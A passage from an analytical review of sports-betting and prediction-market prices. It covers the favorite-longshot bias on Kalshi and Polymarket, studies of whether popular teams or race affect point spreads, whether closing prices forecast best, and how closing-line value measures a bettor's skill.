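| Average return after fees | −9.6% | −31.5% |
| Share of contracts bought at 1–10 cents | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| Share of contracts bought at 90–99 cents | 56.5% | 43.5% |

Makers get better prices because they wait for someone to accept their offer, but they still lost money on the cheapest contracts. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about an event's probability and those with the strongest opinions become takers. In the model, makers would earn their highest returns on cheap contracts if traders' beliefs were right on average, but the opposite happened. The model fitted the data only when the average belief was 6 to 12 percent of the way from the true probability toward 50 percent. If it were 9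 percent of the way, traders would on average estimate a true 5 percent chance at about 9 percent.

The model supports misjudged probabilities over disagreement alone as the explanation, but it does not test a love of risk, because it assumes traders care only about expected profit. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6 percent on average. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that professional investors had not competed this profit away because the markets were small, the returns were very uncertain, and few people knew about the pattern. The bias may already be fading. The slope of the win rate on the price fell from 1.048 in 2024 to 1.021 in early 2025, where 1 means no bias of this kind.

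Sports do not have their own category in these results. Kalshi began taking sports bets only in January 2025, and the findings were similar when the category that includes sports was excluded.

### Polymarket and the choice of weights

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They defined longshots as purchases below 10 cents and favorites as purchases at 90 cents or more, and calculated returns before fees as if every buyer had held the contract until it settled. Polymarket groups related markets into events, such as "Presidential Election Winner 2024", which had a separate market for each candidate. The result depends on whether each market, each dollar or each event gets equal weight.

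| What counts equally | Return on longshots | Return on favorites |
|---|---|---|
| Each market | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

Suppose bets on longshots gain 20 percent in an event with one market and lose 20 percent in each of the nine markets of another event. The average return is −16 percent across markets but zero across events. If bettors put 99 percent of their money into the nine-market event, the average return per dollar bet is −19.6 percent.

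On Polymarket, too, longshots did worse in events with many markets and in the events that attracted the most longshot money. The dollar-weighted average describes what bettors lost as a group, but a few heavily traded events dominate it, and its 95 percent interval runs from −47 to +8 percent. Weighting events equally is closer to counting independent outcomes, although some events contain alternative answers to one question and others contain several loosely related questions.

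The differences between subjects are just as large.

| Subject | Longshots, each market equal | Longshots, each dollar equal | Favorites, each market equal | Favorites, each dollar equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.64% | +0.54% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23% | +0.14% |

Politics and crypto contracts show the bias under both weightings, but sports contracts show it under neither. The dollar-weighted sports estimate is too imprecise to be of much use, with an interval from −75 to +111 percent. The market-weighted interval is much narrower, from −0.9 to +5.8 percent, and rules out losses like those in politics. This estimate is not a direct test of pre-game prices, because it covers every kind of sports contract, including those on questions other than who wins, and includes trades made during play. But it is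 consistent with the good calibration of Kalshi's NBA closing prices.

The Polymarket data fit neither of the main explanations based on customers' behavior very well. If a group of risk-lovers sustained the bias, they should bear an outsized share of the losses. The tenth of accounts that had most favored longshots in the past made 26.6 percent of the next month's longshot purchases by value, but they lost 22.0 percent on those purchases, close to the 20.3 percent that everyone else lost.

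On Polymarket, the largest gaps between price and win rate were around 35 cents, where contracts won about six percentage points less often than their price implied, and around 60 cents, where they won about seven points more often. Below 10 cents, the gap was at most about half a point. If traders were misjudging small probabilities, the largest errors should be at the extremes. Sports, which had more markets than any other subject, also did not show the bias that a general habit of overrating unlikely events should produce. One possible reason is that sports traders can compare a Polymarket price with the odds at a dozen sportsbooks, while most political questions have no such benchmark.

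## Do popular teams cost too much?

Bettors often suspect that popular teams are overpriced. If so, when two teams have the same true chance of beating the same opponent in the same arena, the market gives the more widely followed team a higher implied probability. Its backers would then pay too much, and a forecaster who relies on the price would overestimate its chances.

The claim confuses two things that Dmochowski separates, the public's lean toward one side and the bookmaker's shading of the price. Suppose 75 percent of the money on the Chargers–Chiefs game is on the Chiefs, whose implied probability is 64 percent. The public leans toward them by 11 percentage points. If their true chance is 62 percent, the bookmaker has also shaded the price by two points. If it is 64 percent, there is no shading, and the price is a good forecast however lopsided the betting. Some sportsbooks publish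 the share of money on each side, so anyone can see a lean. Shading depends on the true chance, so detecting it takes the results of many games.

### Why a bookmaker might shade

The usual argument for shading comes from Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*. If local customers prefer the local team, a bookmaker can make that team's terms slightly worse and still attract most of the bets. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, an earlier version, gives the bookmaker's expected profit on a point-spread bet:

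profit = (2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

Here p is the chance that a team covers (beats the spread), and f is the share of the money bet on that team. The surcharge on losing bets, v, is 0.1 at the usual price of −110. The bookmaker's expected profit is given as a fraction of the amount bettors stand to win. If p is 50 percent, that profit is 5 percent however the money is split.

Suppose the popular team attracts 60 percent of the money at a fair spread, and its share drops by 2.5 percentage points for every percentage point the bookmaker cuts from its chance of covering.

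| Popular team's chance of covering | Its share of the money | Bookmaker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 5.0% |
| 49% | 57.5% | 5.3% |
| 48% | 55% | 5.4% |
| 47% | 52.5% | 5.3% |
| 46% | 50% | 5.0% |

If the public responds to price at a steady rate, the bookmaker's most profitable price is halfway between the fair price and the price that balances the book. Skilled bettors also limit shading, because at −110, shading by more than 2.4 percentage points makes it profitable for them to bet the other side.

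Levitt's data came from a contest at an online sportsbook in the 2001–02 NFL season. The 285 entrants paid $250 each and picked five games a week against the spread. According to AcaWiki's *Why are Gambling Markets Organised So Differently from Financial Markets?*, a summary of the published article, they made 19,770 picks on 242 games. Random picks would have split closer than 55–45 in about two-thirds of the games. The actual split was that close in only a fifth, and in almost a tenth, more than 80 percent of the picks were on one team. Levitt estimated that prices exploiting these preferences raised the bookmaker's profit from 5.0 to 6.16 percent.

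The evidence that the picks were lopsided is convincing, but the evidence of extra profit is weaker. With splits like these, luck alone gives the average profit over 242 games a standard error of about two points, so a gain of 1.16 points could easily be chance. Levitt also relied on earlier studies that found NFL underdogs and home teams covered more than half the time. All the picks counted equally, so the data could not show whether a few people with large bankrolls were betting the other way. The entrants leaned toward favorites and visiting teams, but Levitt did not measure how popular the teams were.

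In *An Analysis of the Last Hour of Betting in the NFL*, Paul and Weinbach found that nearly a quarter of the bets at the offshore sportsbooks they studied arrived in the hour before kickoff. When the favorite's share of the bets rose during that hour, betting on the underdog earned a statistically significant profit.

### Profit needs a lean and a shaded price

Levitt's formula assumes that the public's money is unrelated to the result once the price is known. Dmochowski dropped that assumption in September 2026 and derived a more general formula, the "profit–bias identity" of his title. For a bet with the same payout on both sides and no ties, the bookmaker's expected profit per dollar staked is

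profit = hold + 2(1 + φ)[θλ + F(1 − F)δ]

Here φ is the profit on a winning one-dollar bet (0.909 at −110), θ is the shading toward the home team, λ is the lean toward it, and F is the chance that a bet on it loses. The last term, δ, is the home team's average share of the money in games where it fails to cover, minus its average share in games where it covers.

A bookmaker can therefore earn more than its hold in only two ways. One is to shade toward the side that the public prefers. In the table above, shading of two percentage points and a lean of five add 2 × 1.909 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.4 percentage points, to a hold of 4.5 percent. (The total of 4.9 percent is the same profit as the table's 5.4 percent, which is measured against the money to be won instead of the money staked.) Because the formula multiplies shading by lean, either one alone adds nothing. The other way is for the public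 to bet more on the sides that end up losing. If the home team attracts 55 percent of the money in games where it fails to cover and 50 percent in games where it covers, the bookmaker's profit roughly doubles to 9.3 percent, even if home teams cover exactly half the time.

Dmochowski tested whether popular teams are overpriced, using hourly DraftKings prices and shares of money bet on the run line, baseball's fixed 1.5-run handicap, for 1,139 games from the summer of 2026. The public leaned toward favorites by 29.6 points when the home team was favored and 24.5 when the visitors were. The bookmaker earned an estimated 5.20 percent of the money staked (95 percent interval 0.88 to 9.35), and its hold was 4.39 percent. On average, the price overstated the home side's chance of covering by 0.48 points, which could easily be due to chance.

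With a lean that large, each point of shading toward the public's side would have added 1.35 percent to the bookmaker's profit, so the data rule out shading of more than 3.7 points. Dmochowski reports no detectable shading but does not claim that the prices were accurate. Mispricing unrelated to the lean would barely affect the profit. In his simulations, the test detected five points of shading 88 percent of the time when it matched the lean and 6 percent of the time when it did not.

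The bound is also too loose to refute Levitt. With this hold, a bookmaker can shade an even bet by only about 2.3 percentage points before the other side becomes profitable for bettors. Shading by two points would have raised the bookmaker's profit to about 7.1 percent, which is well inside the interval. The study therefore shows that bets can lean heavily to one side without large shading, but its test would probably not have detected a bookmaker following Levitt's advice. Favorites are also not necessarily popular teams.

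At this sportsbook, a rise in the home team's share of the money had no detectable effect on the price over the next 12 hours, so the public did not push the price toward the team it liked. The home team attracted 56.4 percent of the money when it failed to cover and 50.6 percent when it covered, but this was because home favorites drew more money and also covered less often than their price implied. The gap vanished once Dmochowski separated home favorites from home underdogs. Popular teams are often favorites too, so an error in pricing favorites can look like an effect of popularity in a study that doesn't account for this.

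### Popularity in NBA point spreads

*Sentiment Bias in National Basketball Association Betting* (Feddersen, Humphreys and Soebbing, 2018) is the main study of team popularity in NBA betting. It covers more than 32,000 regular-season games from 1981–82 to 2011–12 and measures a team's popularity by the share of its arena's seats filled in the previous season and by its share of the fan vote for the All-Star Game. Attendance depends on the local market and ticket prices, while the All-Star vote is national and harder for a team to influence.

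The researchers first estimated how the spread depended on each team's record so far that season and on the popularity gap between the two teams, measured by attendance or All-Star votes. By either measure, the spread favored the home team more when it was the more popular team. They report that each extra one percent of attendance was worth 1.3 points on the spread, and each extra one percent of All-Star votes was worth 0.2 points.

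The attendance figure cannot be right as stated. At 1.3 points per percentage point, the average gap between two teams, 16.5 percent, would be worth 21 points, more than the spread on almost any NBA game. The 1.3 points probably correspond to a gap of 100 percentage points, between a full arena and an empty one. The average gap would then be worth about 0.2 points. Soebbing also said the effect is usually a fraction of a point in Brown (2019), *Bookmakers capitalize on fans' emotions to turn a profit, new research shows*, an article from his university that repeats the 1.3 points. His example was an April 1996 game in which Michael Jordan's Chicago Bulls were 20-point favorites at home against Philadelphia. He said some of the 20 points reflected the Bulls' popularity.

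The attendance estimate means little if the regression was run as the article describes, with a separate constant for every team in every season. A team's attendance last season is a single number that applies to all its games this season, so those constants already absorb it, and more data could not separate the two. The All-Star measure avoids this problem because it changes in the middle of each season, when the new vote comes in. By then, however, the vote partly reflects who has been playing well.

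The researchers then checked how often popular teams covered the spread, which should be less than half the time if those teams cost too much. Home teams with a large attendance advantage covered in 51.4 percent of 4,630 games, and those with a large advantage in All-Star votes covered in 50.8 percent of 4,299. Neither rate reaches the 52.4 percent needed to profit from backing them. Betting against them would have lost more, about 7 percent of the money staked for the first group.

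The spread moved with popularity, yet popular teams did not cover less often. One explanation is that the popular teams were better than their records. A win rate after ten games is a rough guide to a team's strength, and a team that filled its arena last year probably had good players who are still there. Bookmakers and bettors know this, so an accurate spread will favor popular teams in a regression that controls only for the current record.

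The shading may also have been real but too small to detect. NBA results vary around the spread with a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, so moving a spread by one point changes a team's chance of covering by about 3.5 percentage points. A shift of 0.2 points changes it by 0.7 percentage points, and detecting that at two standard errors takes about 20,000 games. Bookmakers could shade the spread by nearly 0.7 points before betting against the popular team broke even.

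Feddersen and colleagues conclude that bookmakers shade spreads to increase their profits, but this is hard to reconcile with their own results. By Dmochowski's formula, shading toward popular teams pays only if those teams cover less often than the price implies, and they did not. The researchers suggest that the gain might come from more bets, but they had no data on betting volume.

Their other studies do not strengthen the case for popularity bias in the NBA. *Sentiment Bias and Asset Prices* (Feddersen, Soebbing and Humphreys, 2013) measured popularity by Facebook "Likes" in seven leagues in Europe and North America over two seasons. This time bettors got better prices on popular teams, but those bets were no more likely to win. *Casual bettors and sentiment bias in NBA and NFL betting* (Feddersen, Humphreys and Soebbing, 2020), which covers 2012–13 to 2016–17, found signs of popularity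 bias in bet outcomes in the NFL, especially on weekends, but none in the NBA.

### Better odds on popular soccer clubs

In European soccer, several researchers have found that popular clubs are the better bet. In *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football*, Forrest and Simmons (2008) used Interwetten's odds on 1,510 matches in Spain's top division from 2001 to 2005. They estimated each club's chance of winning from its implied probability, whether it was at home, and the difference between the two clubs' average home crowds in the previous season. At the same price, a club that had drawn 10,000 more spectators than its opponent won about 2 percentage points more often than a club whose crowds had been the same size as its opponent's. In 907 Scottish matches, using William Hill's odds, the difference was about 5 points.

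In a test of the Spanish result on the following season, betting on every club whose crowd advantage exceeded 10,000 lost 8.9 percent over 112 bets. Raising the threshold to 20,000 cut the loss to 2.3 percent over 70 bets. The paper compares these losses with 16 percent for random betting, which looks too high, since a bookmaker with a margin of 13.8 percent keeps 12.1 percent of stakes. Luck could also move the return on 112 bets by about eight percentage points. The later season therefore fits the pattern but adds little evidence for it.

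Levitt and the British economist Kuypers each model bettors who have already decided to bet on the match, so a worse price on one team sends some of them to the other. In Kuypers's example, six of ten bettors are Manchester United fans, and the bookmaker gains by shortening the odds on United. Forrest and Simmons doubt that fans behave this way, and compare it with expecting United fans to buy Liverpool shirts once United shirts become too expensive. A fan who dislikes the price is more likely to skip the bet or find another bookmaker, and if enough fans do that, the bookmaker earns more by offering them better odds.

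Whether popular teams cost too much depends on competition between bookmakers. At the time, all but one of the Las Vegas sportsbooks used the same odds-setting agency, so shopping around was hardly worthwhile, while European customers could compare bookmakers on a website. Forrest and Simmons use this difference to explain why earlier American studies found the opposite. Avery and Chevalier found unusually large losses on glamorous NFL teams, and Strumpf found that illegal bookmakers in New York gave worse terms on local teams.

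The 2018 article by Feddersen and colleagues describes two more soccer studies. Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch found better odds on popular English clubs, particularly on weekends, when more casual bettors take part. They attributed the better odds to bookmakers trying to win loyal customers. Flepp, Nüesch and Franck studied bets on whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals. About 80 percent of the money was on more than 2.5, but there was no sign that bookmakers had shaded the price in response.

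Forrest and Simmons considered another explanation for their result, that bookmakers underrated big clubs' ability to recover from a bad run. They rejected it because bookmakers' odds had forecast soccer results at least as well as the best statistical model of the time. That is reasonable, but it is not a direct test, and as in the NBA, a measure of a club's fan support also reflects its money and talent.

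American bettors can now compare many sportsbooks on their phones, as Europeans could 20 years ago. If competition explains the soccer discounts, any surcharge on popular NBA teams should have shrunk since legalization in 2018, and might have become a discount. All the NBA popularity studies described here use games from before legalization.

### Race and the spread

In *Racial Biases and Market Outcomes*, Igan, Pinheiro and Smith (2014) looked for racial bias in the point spreads of 14,785 NBA games from 1993–94 to 2007–08. For each additional Black starter a team had relative to its opponent, the spread favored the team by about 0.36 more points, and the team did 0.24 points worse against the spread. The researchers suggest that bettors may overrate teams with more Black players or may enjoy backing them, but they cannot distinguish the two with their data.

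The researchers believe that bookmakers built the bias into the spread to exploit bettors, as in Levitt's account. In later seasons, the movement from the opening spread to the closing one was unrelated to race, so the public's bets were probably not the cause. But the public's lean was small, with each additional Black starter associated with about 0.4 percentage points more of the money. A 0.24-point shift in the spread changes the chance of covering by about 0.8 percentage points. By Dmochowski's formula, the two together would earn the bookmaker about one cent per $100 staked, which is little reason to distort a price.

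The paper also claims that it was profitable to bet on the home team whenever it had more white starters than the visitors (the researchers count everyone who is not Black as white). These bets won 53.3 percent of the time in 5,072 games, for a stated return of 3.6 percent. At −110, however, that win rate returns only about 1.8 percent, and the returns the paper lists for separate groups of games average about the same. The win rate is also only 1.3 standard errors above break-even.

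The strategy looked better when the home team had exactly two more white starters, winning 56.0 percent of 1,331 bets, but it lost money when the home team had one more. Betting on the team with more white starters, home or away, lost 1.3 percent. The researchers found these rules in the same games they used to measure the profits, so the rules would need to work in later seasons before anyone could rely on them. The evidence that race was related to errors in the spread is stronger than the evidence that anyone could have made money from it.

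### Testing for a popularity bias

These studies suggest what a sound test would look like. It would add two variables to the calibration regression of results (Y) on prices (p), with one row per game from the home team's side:

Y = a + b × p + c × popularity + d × strength

Popularity is the difference between the two teams in a measure chosen before the season, such as the previous All-Star vote, and strength is the difference in a measure such as last season's win rate. If popularity and strength add no information beyond the price, c and d are zero. If bets on popular teams are overpriced, c is negative.

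The regression includes a strength variable because popular teams tend to be good, and without it, mispricing of good teams would look like mispricing of popular ones. Popular teams also tend to be favorites, so the result should hold whether the bookmaker's margin is removed by proportional scaling or equal subtraction. If the market misjudges a team for a whole season, the pricing errors for that team's games are correlated, and the standard errors should allow for this.

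The popularity measure has to be fixed before the games are played. As a check, Igan and colleagues added measures from the same season as the games, including the number of players each team had in the All-Star Game. Each additional All-Star was associated with an increase of about 7.6 percentage points in a team's chance of covering, an estimate 13 times its standard error. This isn't evidence that famous teams were bargains, because players become All-Stars partly because their teams have been doing better than expected, and nobody betting in November knew who would be picked in midseason.

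Most fans who suspect a bias have one team in mind, and one team plays too few games to settle the matter. Suppose its implied probability is 60 percent in every game. Over an 82-game season, the standard error of its win rate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 82) = 5.4 percentage points

so a perfectly priced team could easily win 55 or 65 percent of its games. If its true chance is 57 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting the three-point bias at the usual 5 percent significance level takes about 2,100 games, or 25 seasons. Over that long, the team would have replaced its entire roster several times, and it might not even have stayed popular.

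Smaller biases are even harder to detect. Finding a bias of two percentage points would take about 4,700 games, or 57 seasons for one team. At the average NBA margin, a bias that size is too small to bet against at a profit, so a bookmaker could keep it up indefinitely.

Checking every team makes false alarms likely. If all 30 NBA teams are fairly priced and a researcher tests each one at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one looks biased is

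1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79 percent

treating the tests as independent, which is nearly true. The team that stands out will usually have a story to go with it, such as a famous player or a large home city. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5 percent, the researcher would have to ignore any gap smaller than about 3.1 standard errors. For one season, that is 17 points, so a team with an implied probability of 60 percent would have to win fewer than 43 percent of its games to count as overpriced.

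Pooling teams is more practical. The five teams with the most All-Star votes the year before together play about 400 games a season, so a bias of three percentage points shared by all five would be detectable in five or six seasons. This would show whether popular teams as a group cost too much, but not whether any particular one does.

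## Is the closing price the best forecast?

Bettors and researchers usually treat the closing price as the best available forecast of a game. It comes after the latest injury news, and after everyone who disagreed with an earlier price has had a chance to bet against it. Betting limits are also highest near the start, so skilled bettors whom a bookmaker still accepts can stake the most then. In the NBA, teams announce starting line-ups half an hour before tipoff, so bookmakers set earlier prices without some of the most important news.

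These are reasons to expect the last price to be the most accurate, but late bets can also come from people who know less than the early bettors did. Whether the closing price is better depends on how much of the price movement before a game turns out to be right.

### How much of a price move holds up

Suppose a team's implied probability rises from 50 percent a day before a game to 56 percent at the close. If such teams win 56 percent of the time, the whole rise holds up. If they win 53 percent, half of it does. If b is the share that holds up, the best forecast is

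earlier price + b × (closing price − earlier price)

and the closing price improves on the earlier price's Brier score by

(2b − 1) × average squared move

The close is therefore the better forecast only if b is above one half. If b is exactly one half, the two prices are equally accurate, and their average is more accurate than either.

Angelini and De Angelis estimated this share for the last 24 hours before 1,421 NBA games on Kalshi by regressing the result on the price at the start of that period and the change from then to the close. The coefficient on the change, b, was 1.29, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 percent interval from about 0.87 to 1.72. Taken literally, this means prices moved too little, and a ten-point rise should have been a 13-point rise. But the estimate is only 1.3 standard errors above one, so it is consistent with prices that moved by the right amount, though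 not with a b of one half.

The Brier score fell from 0.204 to 0.199 over the same day. The improvement of 0.0046 has a standard error of 0.0013, much smaller than the standard error of either score, because both prices forecast the same games. By the formula above, this improvement corresponds to a typical price change of about seven percentage points if b is 1, or a little over five if b is 1.29.

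On Polymarket, Jia and colleagues found a similar improvement for the 2026 season, from 0.2047 a day before the game to 0.1999 an hour before. The chance that a randomly chosen winner had a higher price than a randomly chosen loser rose from 74.1 to 75.3 percent. Their price is an average of all earlier trades, so these figures probably understate the improvement in the latest trades. They also tried to correct the price six hours before tipoff with a model that included recent price moves, but it did not improve the forecasts. If traders had habitually pushed prices too far, the model should have improved them by undoing part of each move.

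Football lines also become more informative as the game approaches. Miller and Rapach (2013) found this in *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* by testing whether one forecast contains all the useful information in another. They also found pricing errors related to measures of bettors' sentiment, so a price can be better than every earlier price and still leave out useful information.

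### When prices move too far

The main evidence that the closing price is not the best forecast comes from Moskowitz, whose data cover 59,592 games in the four major American leagues and end in 2013. He compared the return from the opening price to the closing price with the return from the closing price to the result. A regression of the second return on the first would have a slope of 0 if price moves were exactly right, and −1 if they were pure noise, because the second return would then fully reverse the first.

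For NBA point spreads, the slope was about −0.5, so a team whose spread moved from four points to six performed on average like a five-point favorite. The slope was similar for bets on the total number of points and in the other leagues, and it was also negative for NBA moneylines. A slope of −0.5 corresponds only roughly to a b of one half, because he used returns and not probabilities. On that estimate, the closing spread was no more accurate than the opening one.

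Errors in the data could explain part of this result. Both returns are calculated from the closing price, so if a database records that price too high, the first return looks too large and the second too small. Such errors push the slope toward −1 even if bettors reacted correctly to the news. Since the line did not move in most games, a modest number of errors could account for a noticeable share of the recorded moves.

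Moskowitz's test of momentum does not have this problem, because it relates price moves to a team's earlier games. He measured recent form over the previous one to eight games in several ways, including margins of victory and the returns from betting on the team. Spreads moved toward the team in better form between the open and the close, and the game results then fully reversed that movement. The opening price already reflected recent form correctly, and bettors counted it again. The effect was stronger in the first quarter of a season, when there is less evidence about how good each team is.

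The momentum result matters less for a forecaster using NBA moneylines, where the early movement was mostly insignificant and the reversal negligible. Moskowitz suggests that professional bettors may be more active in moneylines. Betting against momentum at NBA closing prices gained about 0.5 percent a year before costs, and combining it with two other signals gained about 2.6 percent. Moskowitz puts the cost of betting at about 10 percent, which is closer to the surcharge on a losing bet than to the hold (4.5 percent at −110), but the gains were too small to cover either.

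Newer evidence from baseball suggests that the last price can be worse than an earlier one. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* (Simon, 2024) followed the odds at four sportsbooks from opening to closing for 3,681 games. The forecasts were mostly reliable, but for weekend day games, forecasts at the start of the game were significantly worse than those 90 minutes earlier. Casual bettors are a plausible cause, since more of them are probably free to bet on a weekend afternoon. However, a difference confined to one part of the schedule can arise by chance when a researcher compares many times and groups.

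Simon also found that price changes before each game tended to reverse, so a rise was more likely to be followed by a fall than it would be if every change reflected fresh news. Some simple betting rules would have earned a significant profit. These results contradict even the weak form of market efficiency and suggest that baseball bettors overreact.

Dmochowski also found signs that baseball bettors get worse as the game approaches. In games with a home underdog, his estimate of the public's prediction error rose from 46.9 percent (±2.6) when the line appeared to 52.0 percent (±2.1) at the start of the game. Only the early bets did better than a coin toss. But these figures measure the public's bets, not the price, so they do not show that the price became less accurate.

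These studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Bouchard (2019), a Harvard thesis on more than 88,000 baseball games from 1977 to 2018, found that moneyline forecasts became more precise over time, especially from the late 1990s to the early 2000s. An error in one period's prices may be absent from another's. The Kalshi estimate comes from 2025 and 2026, concerns win probabilities and covers only the last day. For an NBA win probability today, it is more relevant than an estimate for point spreads before 2013, and it supports using the closing price.

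### Teams with nothing left to play for

The closing price can be more accurate than the opening price and still be wrong in games that bettors could have identified in advance. Krieger, Pace and colleagues (2015), in *Anchoring, affect, and efficiency of sports gaming markets around playoff positioning*, studied NFL and NBA teams that had secured a playoff place before the regular season ended. Such teams may rest their stars or play with less effort. The researchers kept only games in which the opponent had not yet secured a place, and separated teams that could still change their seed (their position in the playoff draw) from teams that could not.

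The table shows how often the secured team failed to cover the spread. Some rows overlap. At −110, bets against the team make a profit only if it fails to cover more than 52.4 percent of the time.

| Team's situation | Games | Failed to cover opening spread | Failed to cover closing spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, playoff place secured | 536 | 51.9% | 51.1% |
| NBA, seed fixed, next three games | 117 | 62.4% | 59.8% |
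| NBA, seed fixed, all remaining games | 165 | 58.2% | 55.8% |
| NFL, playoff place secured | 160 | 57.5% | 55.6% |
| NFL, seed fixed | 38 | 63.2% | 57.9% |
| NFL, top seed secured | 19 | 78.9% | 73.7% |

In the NBA, securing a playoff place made little difference, presumably because most of these teams were still competing for a better seed. Once the seed was fixed, the opening spread overrated them. In the next three games, their opponents did about 3.6 points better than the opening spread implied and 2.8 points better than the closing spread implied, so the market had corrected only about a fifth of the error. The closing spread corrected the whole error in just one small group, the 30 NFL games played immediately after a team's seed became fixed, where exactly half of the teams failed to cover it.

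The error in the opening line is partly excusable because coaches often decide whom to rest after the line appears, but a bookmaker could still have allowed for the average effect. Krieger and his co-authors suggest that bettors stayed too close to the first price they saw and liked to back successful teams.

The samples are too small to show that the closing spread was still wrong. Over 165 games, the standard error of the NBA rate is almost four percentage points, so 55.8 percent is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50 percent. For the next three games, the closing rate is about two standard errors above 50 percent, but the researchers tried several groupings, which makes a chance result of that size more likely. The data also end in 2012, and bettors have had years to learn about the pattern.

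If the error was real, a calibration plot of all games would not have shown it, because the 165 games make up only about 1.5 percent of the NBA schedule over the nine seasons studied. A strategy that bet only on those games would have faced closing prices that were wrong by several points, even though closing prices as a whole were accurate.

### Measuring a bet against the close

Many bettors judge their bets by closing-line value, which compares the odds they took with the closing odds on the same side. In decimal odds, the simplest version is

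closing-line value = odds taken / closing odds − 1

Suppose a bettor takes odds of 2.10 on a team, and the closing odds are 1.95 on both sides. The closing-line value is 2.10/1.95 − 1, or 7.7 percent. This overstates the bettor's advantage because the closing odds include the bookmaker's margin. Each side's raw probability is 51.3 percent, and removing the margin leaves 50 percent, or fair odds of 2.00. The closing-line value against the fair odds is 2.10/2.00 − 1, or 5 percent, which is also the bet's average profit if the team has a 50 percent chance of winning. At odds of 2.00, the bettor would have a raw closing-line value of 2.6 percent but would only break even on average.

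When the teams are unequal, whether a bet looks profitable against the closing price can depend on how the margin is removed. If the Chargers close at 2.65 and the Chiefs at 1.50, a bet on the Chargers at 2.80 has a raw closing-line value of 5.7 percent. The bet has an expected profit of 1.2 percent after proportional scaling, but an expected loss of 1.4 percent after the power method. A bettor who regularly backs underdogs could therefore look skilled under one method and unskilled under the other.

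Miller and Davidow, in *Excerpt From New Book ‘The Logic Of Sports Betting’*, give a rule of thumb that an average closing-line value of at least half the hold is promising. They measure closing-line value as the rise in the break-even rate, in percentage points. In their example, the hold is 4 percent and the break-even rate rises from 42 percent when the bettor places the bet to 45 percent at the close. The rule is nearly the same as removing the margin by equal subtraction. A 4 percent hold is a margin of about 4.2 points, and taking half of that from 45 percent leaves 42.9 percent. This is just above the 42 percent needed to break even, so the bet earns about 2 percent on average.

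Beating the close is often not enough to make a profit because of the size of the bookmaker's margin. In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, Whelan collected moneylines for 3,670 NBA games from 2022–23 to 2024–25, at six times between 24 hours and ten minutes before tipoff. About ten sportsbooks quoted each bet, and he used the median of their last quotes as the closing price. He sorted all the quotes into ten equal groups by their raw closing-line value.

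About half of the quotes had a positive closing-line value, but three of the five groups with positive values made no profit. The second-best group had an average closing-line value of 5 percent and returned 0.2 percent, while the best group returned 11.4 percent. Among quotes from a full day before the game, the best group returned 16 percent and the worst lost 25 percent.

These results agree with the view that NBA closing prices are accurate. The average loss on all bets was 4.5 percent. If the closing price is right, odds 5 percent better than the close should return 1.05 × 0.955 − 1, or about 0.3 percent, which is close to the 0.2 percent that Whelan found. If half of each price move had been a mistake, bets on teams whose odds had shortened should have done noticeably worse. The comparison is imperfect, since some quotes had a high closing-line value only because one sportsbook was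 out of line with the others, not because the market later moved.

Bettors could not have identified the best group in advance, because a bet's group is known only when the game starts. Whelan's main point is that bettors can have a positive average closing-line value and still lose money. He also warns against the common advice to bet early in pursuit of positive closing-line value. If a bettor has no special information, early prices will move against them about as often as in their favor.

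### Why bettors prefer it to profit

Profit is a very noisy measure of skill. An even-money bet wins or loses the whole stake, so the standard deviation of its return is about 100 percent, while a good bettor's advantage may be only 3 percent. The number of bets needed to detect an advantage e is roughly

n = (2.8 × s / e)²

where s is the standard deviation of the measure from bet to bet. The 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5 percent significance level.

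| Measure | Standard deviation per bet | Bets needed to detect a 3% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on even-money bets | 100% | about 8,700 |
| Closing-line value, more variable | 10% | about 87 |
| Closing-line value, less variable | 5% | about 22 |

A bettor who bet on every regular-season NBA game would need seven seasons to place 8,700 bets. For longshots at odds of 5.00, the standard deviation of the return is about 200 percent, and the bettor would need about 35,000 bets instead of 8,700. Closing-line value varies by only a few percentage points from bet to bet, so a few dozen bets can show that prices consistently move in the bettor's favor. Sportsbooks can therefore identify skilled customers and restrict their stakes long before those customers have won much.

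Buchdahl gives similar figures in *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*. For an advantage of 5 percent, he estimates that ruling out chance might take several thousand bets using profits, but only 50 using closing-line value. He also describes 952 soccer bets placed when a bookmaker's odds were better than those implied by Pinnacle's. The odds then shortened or stayed the same in 756 cases, and the average shortening was 3.94 percent. He calculates that 65 bets would have been enough to show that this was not luck. The article is on the website of a company that sells alerts about changes in Pinnacle's odds, so it also advertises the method.

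The arithmetic assumes that the bets are independent. If a bettor backs five underdogs on the same night because of one theory about tired teams, the prices may all move for the same reason, and the five bets would then provide less evidence than five independent bets.

### Who moved the price?

A bet's expected return depends on how often the bettor's own selections win:

expected return = odds taken × chance of winning, given that the bettor chose this bet − 1

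Closing-line value uses the closing probability as a bet's true chance of winning. This is correct if closing prices are calibrated on the bets that the strategy selects. Good calibration across all games is not enough, because a strategy may select the few games in which the closing price is wrong.

In the example above, the bettor took odds of 2.10 and the fair closing probability was 50 percent. If the margin was the same when the bettor placed the bet, odds of 2.10 imply a fair probability of 46.4 percent. The bettor's average return over many such bets depends on how much of the rise from 46.4 to 50 percent is reflected in how often they win.

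| Share of the rise that holds up | True chance of winning | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.0% | +5.0% |
| Half | 48.2% | +1.25% |
| One third | 47.6% | 0% |
| None | 46.4% | −2.5% |

All four bettors have a closing-line value of 5 percent after the margin is removed.

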